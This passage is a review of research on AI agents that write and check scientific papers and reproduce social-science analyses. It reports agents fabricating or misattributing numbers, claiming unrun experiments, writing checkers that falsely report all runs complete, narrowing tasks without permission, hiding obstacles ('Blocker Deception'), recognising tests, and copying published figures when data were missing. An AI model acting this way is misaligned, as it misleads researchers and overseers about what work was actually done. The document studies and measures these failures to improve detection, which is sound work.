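These counts total 304, or an average of nearly three kinds of fault per failed paper. Few papers had results typed into the code, but half of all the papers claimed work that had never happened. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines another fault in papers from the same benchmark, in which a number comes from a real run but the wrong one.

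The agents also left method or protocol requirements unmet in 120 papers and failed to supply adequate files or records in 128. GPT-6 Astra supplied inadequate files in nine of its 15 papers. The required records included training logs for each random seed and a plan timestamped before the evaluation. Without that plan, a reader can't tell whether the agent chose its analysis before or after seeing the results.

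Problems with the method and the records were more common than missed scientific targets, which affected 83 papers. Under strict grading, only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both integrity and completeness, but it fell short on sufficiency.

Human authors also publish papers that differ from their code. Brodeur and colleagues found discrepancies or coding errors in about a quarter of the papers they checked, far below the two thirds found here, but the two projects used different checks on different kinds of paper.

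### How much depends on the grading

A paper fails if it fails any one item, so the strict results depend on how long the list is. Suppose a direction had 20 integrity items and an agent passed each one independently 97.8% of the time, which is GPT-6 Astra's average. It would pass all 20 in 0.978²⁰, or about 64%, of its papers. At Claude Opus 5.5's average of 90.4%, it would do so in about 13%. Because a single failure is enough to fail a paper, Opus 5.5 could pass more items than GPT-5.6 Sol and still have fewer papers without a fault.

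However, strict grading explains only a small part of the 114 failures. Under lenient grading, 31 papers pass integrity instead of 21, and 104 still fail. All ten additional passes come from the three agents that already had some.

A more serious weakness is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded its own papers and gave them the highest marks. A model that misreads a requirement when it writes a paper may misread it in the same way when it grades one. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra for its consistency, though they acknowledge that a consistent judge can still be wrong. On a sample of 52 papers, GPT-6 Astra's four gradings agreed on integrity 86.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5.

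They therefore compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with the scientists' opinions. Each scientist answered questions about three anonymous papers on their own direction. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the direction's goal, and the judge's verdicts matched all of them. They also named 133 major weaknesses of the kind a journal reviewer would raise. The items covered about 125 of these, and the judge's verdicts matched about 104, a recall of 78%. On broader questions of scientific quality and impact, recall was 48%. One scientist complained that a paper did not "tell a story", which a list of items is unlikely to capture.

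This comparison provides little evidence about false positives, because a judge that failed every item would have agreed with every criticism. It also doesn't directly test the verdicts on integrity, since none of the scientists' questions covered whether the paper's numbers matched the logs. The papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra judged its own work too leniently.

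The causes of GPT-6 Astra's own four integrity failures are also unclear. The seven categories account for at most two of them. The others may have resulted from tied verdicts, which would mean the judge found no definite violation.

Even so, most of the failures are probably real. Six agents fell far short of even the lenient threshold. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results, close to the 84% of papers that failed on integrity here.

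The finding that no paper was sufficient is harder to interpret, because nobody had carried out these follow-ups before and nobody knows whether every target is achievable. In the SNAP direction, the specification's top outcome was a learned description that matched the old method's accuracy with at most half the data, and a lower tier covered a "modest" gain. Only the highest rating passes, so if the grading items use the same tiers, a modest but real improvement counts as a failure. A careful human team might have failed some of these items too.

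### A checker that could not find the missing runs

Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs to learn why the agents fell short, and found three recurring behaviours. A single run could show more than one.

- Lenient self-checking (58 runs): the agent took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.
- Failure to go back (34 runs): the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, but it recorded the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it.
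- Unauthorised narrowing of the task (21 runs): the agent ran fewer experiments, made an easier comparison or pursued a smaller goal without permission.

In one example of lenient self-checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two values of a setting called n_k, 6 and 7. The program it wrote to start the experiments mistakenly listed the four families only at n_k = 7.

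The agent also wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but it reused the launcher's list for this check when it should have used the original plan. The program found an output for every entry on the list and reported "41/41" runs complete, even though the four experiments at n_k = 6 had never started.

This checker could detect a scheduled run that had crashed, but not a run missing from the schedule. If the rest of the plan was on the schedule, a checker built from the plan would have reported 41 of 45. Further rounds of checking did not help because the agent continued to rely on the result in later reviews. The agents in *FeatureArc* had a similar problem when they stopped work because their own tests had passed.

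GPT-5.6 Sol failed to go back in its work on the SNAP direction. Its new method beat the old one when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The agent put considerable effort into improving the method, then acknowledged that the method had also missed the data-efficiency target and done worse than the old one on all three additional metals. It then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete.

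A paper that openly reports such results does not contain a silent error, and a negative result can be worth publishing. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing a goal set in the specification. The agent could have tried another approach, since it had no deadline and GPT-5.6 Sol's median run lasted only 2.9 hours. But outsiders cannot easily tell when a researcher should give up on a method, so identifying this problem takes more judgement than identifying a missing experiment.

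Human researchers also commonly narrow their tasks, often reasonably. A researcher who finds that an experiment would take a month may run a smaller version. Under a protocol, the researcher would ask first or at least disclose the change. If an agent does neither, readers will assume that it ran the full experiment.

The frequencies of these behaviours may not apply to the best agents, because the sample may contain few or no runs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three strongest. The paper says that the 64 runs come from 105 submissions and span all nine agents, but the nine agents produced 135 submissions. Other passages also seem to predate the full results. The list of tested models has only seven names, without these two, and one passage still describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check. Some pass rates in the text differ from the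 main table by up to two percentage points.

Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, and one of the lowest scores on the scientists' requirements. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same direction using Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer run always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower. The value for the scientists' requirements was −0.32, so the longer run scored lower in roughly two thirds of the pairs, mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Among runs by the same agent, the value was close to zero. Harder directions may take longer, so more time on a given direction might still help.

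*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found similar departures through expert review and the agents' traces. The agents worked on questions from unpublished AI papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results. The traces showed that the agents had violated instructions. Because the project included only two case studies, it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs.

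### Obstacles missing from the report

Sometimes a problem such as a missing file prevents an agent from following the protocol. The agent can still adhere to the protocol by disclosing the problem. Suppose a study needs data from 12 hospitals and one hospital's file is missing. An agent that averages the other 11 and mentions the gap has reported a limitation. If it doesn't mention the gap, the same average becomes a silent error, because readers will believe it covers all 12.

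OpenAI's newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's safety report on the models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the failure to mention obstacles in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

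The rate could differ in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights the card's further finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, the tests will understate how often it omits them elsewhere.

OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Wu and colleagues' agent similarly ran checks it had skipped after an explicit request. However, the agents in *Into the Unknown* had the rules of conduct from the start, and most of their papers still broke at least one. A harness can detect a missing file without relying on the agent to report it, by comparing the protocol's list of inputs with the files that the program actually opened.

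## Tracing reported numbers to the runs that produced them

In 85 of the 135 agent-written papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Some may be fabricated, meaning that no program ever produced them. Others are misattributed, because a program produced them in a different run, for a different metric or on a different dataset. Misattribution mainly calls for better record-keeping, but an agent that fabricates numbers needs closer policing.

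### Real numbers in the wrong place

In a hypothetical example, an agent trains several versions of an image classifier, picks the one with the best validation accuracy and runs it once on held-out test data. The results file lists a validation accuracy of 0.912 and a test accuracy of 0.874, but the paper reports "a test accuracy of 91.2%". The number is real but misattributed. It also overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the agent chose the version that happened to do best on the validation data. If the paper had reported 93.5% and no run had produced that figure, the number would be fabricated.

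*Beyond fabrication* examines which fault is more common in the papers from *Into the Unknown*, starting with the benchmark's 540 judgments, four for each paper. Papers often failed the checks that compared them with the underlying work. They failed 52% of the checks on whether the code matched the described method and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. Many of the mismatches were modest. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

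Annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they judged 158 traceable to the right result and 53 unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 had a wrong source, meaning they appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had approved. After a correction for this, about 81% of the unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

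| Reported in the paper | Where the value appears in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| Average over three random seeds | The result for a single seed |
| Error of 0.144 for one version of the model | The error of another version |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

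The last row points to a weakness in the 81% figure. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the checker looked up deliberately wrong values, about 88% of them matched an entry. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, about 47 would have had a match, which is how many the annotators found. Misattribution is the more natural explanation when the match is a baseline's score or the result of a single seed, but the number of matches alone cannot establish it. The six numbers without a source don't prove fabrication either, since some came from earlier literature and others may be calculations that the agent never saved.

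The labels seem fairly reliable. Two members of the research team agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. That count includes four labels that one of them revised after a check against the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 stayed the same.

### Why finding the value is not enough

Automated checks of reported numbers existed before AI agents wrote papers, but they used only the paper itself. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used a program called statcheck to examine more than 250,000 p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually report it with the test statistic and degrees of freedom, so statcheck can recalculate it from those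 and compare the two values, allowing for rounding. For example, a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, but the unrounded statistic could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, so statcheck accepts a reported "p < .05".

Half of the papers that used such tests had at least one inconsistent p-value. One in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. statcheck misses most results in tables and any that aren't in the standard format.

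The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible given the sample size. For example, the average of 20 whole-number answers must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. The test would not detect a validation accuracy of 91.2% reported as a test accuracy, because 91.2% is a possible value.

A checker with access to an agent's working files can also search them for the reported value. In *Beyond fabrication*, searching for the value alone accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Such a search would also accept the 91.2%, because 0.912 is in the results file. To catch the error, a checker has to consider what the matching entry describes.

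### Matching a number with its context

The provenance checker in *Beyond fabrication* is an ordinary program that involves no language model. It takes each number from the paper along with the words around it, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It also indexes the numbers in the agent's result files, along with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's code and prose, because writing a number there does not show that a run produced it. The check then has four steps:

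1. **Find candidates.** An entry is a candidate if it rounds to the printed number. For example, 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%. The checker sets aside matches in large blocks of raw data.
2. **Score the context.** The checker counts the words that the number's context shares with each candidate's label, and adjusts for the length of both.
3. **Compare with decoys.** It repeats the scoring for ten nearby values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.
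4. **Certify.** The checker certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The score in the second step is

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words attached to the candidate. If C has nine words, E has ten and they share three, there are 16 different words in total and the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25.

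One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best candidate, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a model. This value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

The checker can still make the mistake in the invented example. Suppose the sentence has nine content words, including "classifier", "test" and "accuracy", and the entry for 0.912 is labelled "classifier validation accuracy". The sentence and the label share two of their ten distinct words, so the score is 2 / (√10 × 3), or about 0.21. If no decoy matches an entry with a similar label, the checker certifies the wrong number. The entry for the real test accuracy has a label that fits the sentence better, but it is never a candidate because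 its value is 0.874.

Such mistakes were uncommon among the labelled numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211, and annotators judged 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92%. The context score raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not improve precision further, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys would therefore matter most if an agent did invent numbers.

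### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker achieves this precision by certifying few numbers, only 23% after the correction for sampling. Annotators judged 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

In one part of the sample, the checker missed 37 sound numbers. Thirteen scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several results and the extra words weakened the match. For six others, the labels of neighbouring results matched equally well. For the remaining 18, a different entry outscored the right one. A number that the checker fails to certify is therefore worth checking, but the failure is not evidence that the agent made it up.

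The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. *Beyond fabrication* attributes this gap to how traceable the numbers are, on the grounds that the checker misses traceable numbers equally often for all agents. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. The checker recognises about a third of traceable numbers on average, but to certify 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers at 92% precision, it must have recognised at least 70% of the traceable ones. Some of the gap probably comes from clearer labels in the files. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also based on only four papers.

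### A language model as verifier, and a second judge

A language model can identify a match even when the labels share few words with the text. *Beyond fabrication* gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three best candidates. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted seven.

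Part of the checker's apparent advantage here comes from accepting fewer numbers of any kind. On the 129 numbers that played no part in tuning either method, each method was right in 89% of its acceptances. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. When only the language model accepted a number, the model was right 80% of the time, so a person would still need to check these numbers.

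Verdicts on whole papers also depend on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same instructions and items as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Opus 5.5 also gave OpenAI's agents the best marks, so an OpenAI judge favouring its own company's agents doesn't fully explain their lead. Compared with the official judge, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The two judges ran in different harnesses with different access to files, which may explain some of their disagreements. No person settled those disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

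### Recomputing numbers during writing

All these methods try to work out afterwards where a number came from. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, have the agent state it while writing. For each number, the agent adds a tag to the paper and writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data, along with a sentence describing what they calculate. After each edit, the harness automatically reruns the recipes. A number passes if three conditions hold:

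- The recipe's result rounds to the printed number.
- The recipe reads at least one data file from outside the paper's folder, and every file it reads has stayed unchanged since the session began. Written notes do not count as data.
- The recipe neither contains the printed number nor does its own rounding.

If an agent types an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe gives 81.8421, the agent receives a message with the correct value and can fix the text at once.

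To test the method, Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers based on ten real research repositories. They drew 300 numbers at random from those the agents had added or changed. People recalculated 122 of these, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors. The recipe check caught 14 of the errors, and a search for stored values caught three. But the recipe check also flagged 24 of 193 numbers that two AI audits had both judged correct, a false-positive rate of about 12%. In some cases the recipe itself was wrong.

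In both errors it missed, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series, while the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones. The validation score would pass in the same way if the agent's recipe read the validation accuracy and described it as test accuracy.

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when the check should run. They planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the papers in response to a review.

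| Check | Planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| None | 3.08 |
| Available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 |
| None, but the harness refused some edits at random | 2.71 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 after the session | 0.12 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with failing numbers | 0 |

An optional check that the agent had to remember to run made almost no difference. With automatic feedback, the agent removed every planted error, even when a note from the "lead author" told it not to weaken the paper's main results. Refusing the edits worked equally well but took more than twice as many turns. With the optional check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper, while Claude Opus 5.5 left none.

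The planted errors were easy to catch because each affected a number that already had a working recipe. The requirement also made Sonnet write less, with 10 to 13 new numbers per paper compared with about 31 without it.

AI reviewers were a poor substitute for the check. When five numbers in a paper contradicted the rest of it, over 90% of reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that revises its paper to raise that score has little incentive to correct the wrong numbers.

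### Traceable numbers from faulty experiments

A number can come from the run that the paper names and still be worthless because the experiment was faulty. Detecting this requires examining the code. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to do this. The agent extracts the results from a paper, compares each with the code and records, runs the code if the answer is still unclear, and gives a verdict. Across 144 AI-generated papers, it verified half of the 6,978 results, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

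"Fabricated" has a broader meaning here than in *Beyond fabrication*. It covers any clear conflict between a paper and its code, data or results, including a real number taken from the wrong run. Of the 1,479 cases, 206 were conflicts over the reported value itself, and in 1,174 the experiment in the code differed from the one in the paper. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of trials that reached their goal, but its evaluation script had started from a fixed rate of 0.85 and added random noise. If the script had saved its output under a clear label, a provenance checker could have certified the number, and rerunning the script would have given a similar one.

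Human reviewers checked the fabrication verdicts on 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 verdicts made with Claude Code as the agent (98.6% precision) and 270 of the 337 made with Codex (80.1%). Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, but these counts suggest that the Claude Code version found at most about half of the fabrications, unless the two agents divided the papers into results differently. Chen and colleagues used the Claude Code version for the full set of papers, so the true share of fabricated results may be well above 21.2%.

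*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that code can reproduce a paper's reported results and still conflict with its claims. The study classed 92 of 188 projects from an automated research system as unverifiable, rather than inconsistent, because they lacked the files needed for a check. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported results in 33 of the remaining 96, but in eight of those 33 the code conflicted with the paper's claims. Across all 96 projects, the most common conflicts were methods that differed substantially from their descriptions and leaks of test data or labels into training.

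A rerun can also fail to match a reported number without showing that the number is wrong. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. The method in the code matched the description, but the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so only the last stage of the program could run. Shen and colleagues therefore classed the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

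## Reproducing social science: human teams, assisted teams and AI agents

Many social science journals require authors to share their data and code so that other researchers can rerun a published analysis and look for mistakes. This takes time and skill, and costs an estimated average of $365 per study in leading economics journals. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomised experiment whether ChatGPT makes people better at this checking. Brodeur also led the re-examination of 110 economics and political science articles.

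### Three kinds of team

The experiment took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The 288 participants, who ranged from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams of about three. Each event used two published studies, one with code in R and one in Stata, another statistical language. The organisers already knew of coding errors in these studies but had not made them public. There were 12 studies in all, since a few served at more than one event. Each team received a study in a language its members knew, and chance decided which arm of the experiment it joined:

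- The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tool.
- The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.
- The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could not read the article, the data or the code themselves. If ChatGPT failed to run an analysis, they could run it on their own computers, but only with code that ChatGPT had given them.

Every team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, find coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that use other reasonable methods). The three tasks were independent, so a team could reproduce a table without noticing an error in the code that produced it. The organisers had reproduced all the selected results beforehand with only small changes, such as new file paths.

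An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims. For example, a mistake in a main variable was a major error, while a missing software package was a minor one. A robustness check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was valid.

### What the teams achieved

The last two columns of the table give differences from the human-only teams, with 95% confidence intervals. They compare teams that worked on the same study at the same event, and adjust for team size, seniority and whether people attended in person.

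| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | Assisted minus human-only | AI-led minus human-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | −2 points (−14 to 11) | −59 points (−77 to −41) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
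| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | −1 point (−22 to 19) | −25 points (−46 to −4) |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% | −1 point (−23 to 22) | −29 points (−54 to −4) |

Assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams, though the interval includes moderate differences in either direction. They were no faster. Among teams that succeeded, the average time was 82 minutes without AI, 93 minutes with assistance and 180 minutes when ChatGPT led. The 11-minute gap between human-only and assisted teams could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

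Every human-only and assisted team proposed at least one good robustness check, but six of the 35 AI-led teams proposed none. Most of their rejected checks were either unclear or repeated the original authors' analyses.

### Reproducing a table without finding its error

Nearly all the human-only and assisted teams reproduced the published numbers using code that contained errors known to the organisers. Across all 103 teams, the average team missed 85% of these errors. Brodeur and colleagues do not give this figure for each arm, but their estimates imply about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams.

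On this measure, the gap between human-only and assisted teams is small and could be zero (4 points, interval −5 to 14). The gap in major errors is clearer. The two measures can differ because a team's count of major errors may include errors the organisers did not know about, and some of the known errors may be minor.

The gap in major errors is only just statistically significant in the simple comparison of averages (p = 0.049). With the adjustments, the p-value is 0.006, just below the threshold set by a strict correction for the seven main outcomes (0.05/7 ≈ 0.007). The counts also varied widely. The standard deviation among human-only teams was about 2.6, larger than their average of 1.70, so a few teams with long lists of errors could have a large influence on the result.

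An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), found a similar gap in major errors but only among teams that used Stata. In the final version, human-only Stata teams still found significantly more major errors than every other group. The result may therefore depend on particular studies or on the people who use Stata.

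The ranking on minor errors changed between the two versions. Human-only teams were ahead in the earlier version, by 1.42 to 0.94, while assisted teams were ahead in the final one, by 1.40 to 1.00. Three of the organisers classified the errors as major or minor, and the totals for each kind changed between versions. The gap in major errors appears in both versions.

Assisted teams also found more major errors than AI-led teams, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment (p = 0.25). Teams reported an average of about 0.7 errors that were not real, with no significant difference between human, assisted and AI-led teams.

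### Why assisted teams may have missed more

One possible explanation, suggested in the 2025 version, is that assisted teams relied too heavily on ChatGPT, following its suggestions without looking further. As evidence, that version reports that assisted teams that sent fewer prompts found more errors and found them sooner. In the final version, the teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer major and minor errors than those that sent more. None of the final differences is significant at the 5% level, so the data neither support the explanation nor rule it out. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of reliance, because a team may send many prompts simply because it is stuck.

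Effort could also have affected the results. Participants became co-authors of the article regardless of how well they did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder in human-only teams, while assisted teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. The experiment did not measure effort, but if they are right, the same could happen when researchers use AI in their ordinary work.

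Human-only and assisted teams found almost the same number of errors in data preparation. The largest gap was in the regressions, where assisted teams found 0.60 fewer errors (interval from −1.26 to 0.06). Regression errors include inconsistently specified control variables, which can be hard to find without closely comparing the article with the code. A team that relied on ChatGPT's summary of either might skip that comparison. This explanation is speculative, because the analysis was exploratory and the interval includes zero.

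In focus groups held in 2025, participants from assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, although the recorded times show no such gain. They already knew the experiment's main results, which may have influenced their other answers.

### Coding agents that rerun the original code

The AI-led arm tested ChatGPT as it was in 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run Python, but the studies' code was in R or Stata, so either it had to translate the code or the team had to run it. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% reproduction rate a likely lower bound for a purpose-built system, which could use better prompts and try several approaches in parallel.

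Coding agents can now do much of what the AI-led teams struggled with. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received the original data and code, without the paper or anything that identified it, and had to report specific results. The benchmark includes only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, for which the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

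Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, including every task in 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, including every task in 35.8% of the papers. The shared code often had missing packages or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, much as Shah and colleagues' agents repaired planted faults in R scripts, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of tasks.

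Most of the remaining errors were silent. Claude Code always delivered an answer, so the roughly 7% of tasks it got wrong showed no sign of failure. These errors were spread over many papers, so 22% of papers had at least one. About a quarter of the answers Codex delivered were wrong.

Claude Code reproduced 78.0% of papers in full, which is the closest comparison to the AI-led teams' 37%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the papers and the selected results differ and the benchmark has no human comparison group. Even so, the 37% figure, from 2024, is clearly out of date as an estimate of what AI can reproduce from working code.

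Alizadeh and colleagues then gave the agents the original article as well. In another version, they also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones.

| Material and instructions | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
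| With the article | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| With the article and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Having the article helped the agents slightly overall but made them worse at recognising an impossible task. When the data were missing, they sometimes took the expected number from the article instead of reporting the problem. A journal that used such an agent to check submissions might then receive confirmation of a result that had not been reproduced.

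Access to the article alone reduced Claude Code's score on impossible tasks from 100% to 63.3%. With the instruction added, the score was 70.0%, so the instruction did no further measurable harm, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the fall from 100% to 70.0% to it. The instruction does seem to have lowered Codex's score, which fell from 90.0% to 60.0%. Each percentage is based on only ten tasks, run three times.

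Showing agents a paper's title and authors can inflate their scores. Claude Code and Codex both got every task right on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that leaves this information visible. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed it, Claude Code got 88.9% of tasks right and Codex got 76.5%.

### Agents that rewrite the analysis from the paper

Writing new code from a paper's description of its methods is a harder test than rerunning the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 48 economics and political science papers. They took the papers from Brodeur's Institute for Replication, which had already confirmed that the results were reproducible.

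A language model first extracted each paper's methods and made copies of its tables with the numbers removed. An agent then received the methods, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. It was not allowed to see the paper, its results or the original code. Kohler and colleagues searched the agents' records for violations and for numbers typed directly into the code. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

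GPT-5.4 in OpenCode did best of the seven combinations of model and harness, with 91% of its regression coefficients having the same sign as the original. The weakest, GPT-5.4 in a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent, reached 75%. For comparison, guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%.

More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original, but only a little over 40% matched almost exactly. The first test is lenient, since if the published coefficient is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, any value from about 0.04 to 0.36 passes. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, but here both analyses used the same data, so faithful code should give nearly the same number.

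These percentages also leave out coefficients that the agent did not produce. When Kohler and colleagues counted those as failures too, in an earlier version of the paper from April 2026, the best agent's sign agreement fell from 91% to 74%, slightly below Claude Code's 75%.

Repeated runs gave noticeably different numbers. Kohler and colleagues had two agents analyse 20 of the papers three times each. For 25–32% of the coefficients compared, two runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Most tables still received similar grades each time, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would miss this variation.

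### When the paper leaves out a step

To find out why the agents' results differed from the originals, Kohler and colleagues had a language model compare the agents' code with the original code and trace each discrepancy to a source. The most common source was a methods section that omitted or misdescribed something the original code did. The second most common was an agent departing from the description it was given, which the strongest agents did less often. Other discrepancies came from missing data or errors in the automatic extraction of the methods.

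In one study, the data identified political parties by number, and the paper did not specify which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. In another, the answers A4 and A5 indicated support for the Democrats, but Claude Code used A1 and A2. Both errors were silent. A third paper did not specify which version of a common test statistic it used, and Claude Code accepted the default of its software package.

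A strong agent can hide such a gap by guessing the missing detail correctly. Its results then match the paper's, and nobody notices that the paper was incomplete. The number of discrepancies attributed to papers therefore depends on the agent as well as on the papers.

The attribution of discrepancies to papers or agents is uncertain. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 discrepancies were meaningful, but of those 49, they confirmed the stated source for only 33, were unsure about ten and rejected six. Using Claude as the judge also changed the share of errors attributed to agents. The finding that papers cause more discrepancies than agents is plausible, especially given the concrete examples, but the exact shares are not reliable.

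Rewriting the code can nevertheless expose problems that a rerun would miss. If a paper says that a regression includes a control variable but the original code leaves it out, a rerun gives the published number, while a rewrite that follows the paper's description probably does not. Someone still has to investigate the mismatch, because it could equally come from a detail the paper omitted or from the agent's own mistake. In the April version, the best agent took an average of 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper, not including the time people would need to investigate mismatches.

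### People working with newer agents

Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether agents find coding errors. Both treated the original results as the correct answers, so an agent that noticed and corrected a mistake in the original code could have lost marks. The agents' high scores therefore do not show that the gap in finding major errors from the 2024 experiment has closed. Benchmarks of automated checkers, such as CRED, also do not show how well people work with such tools.

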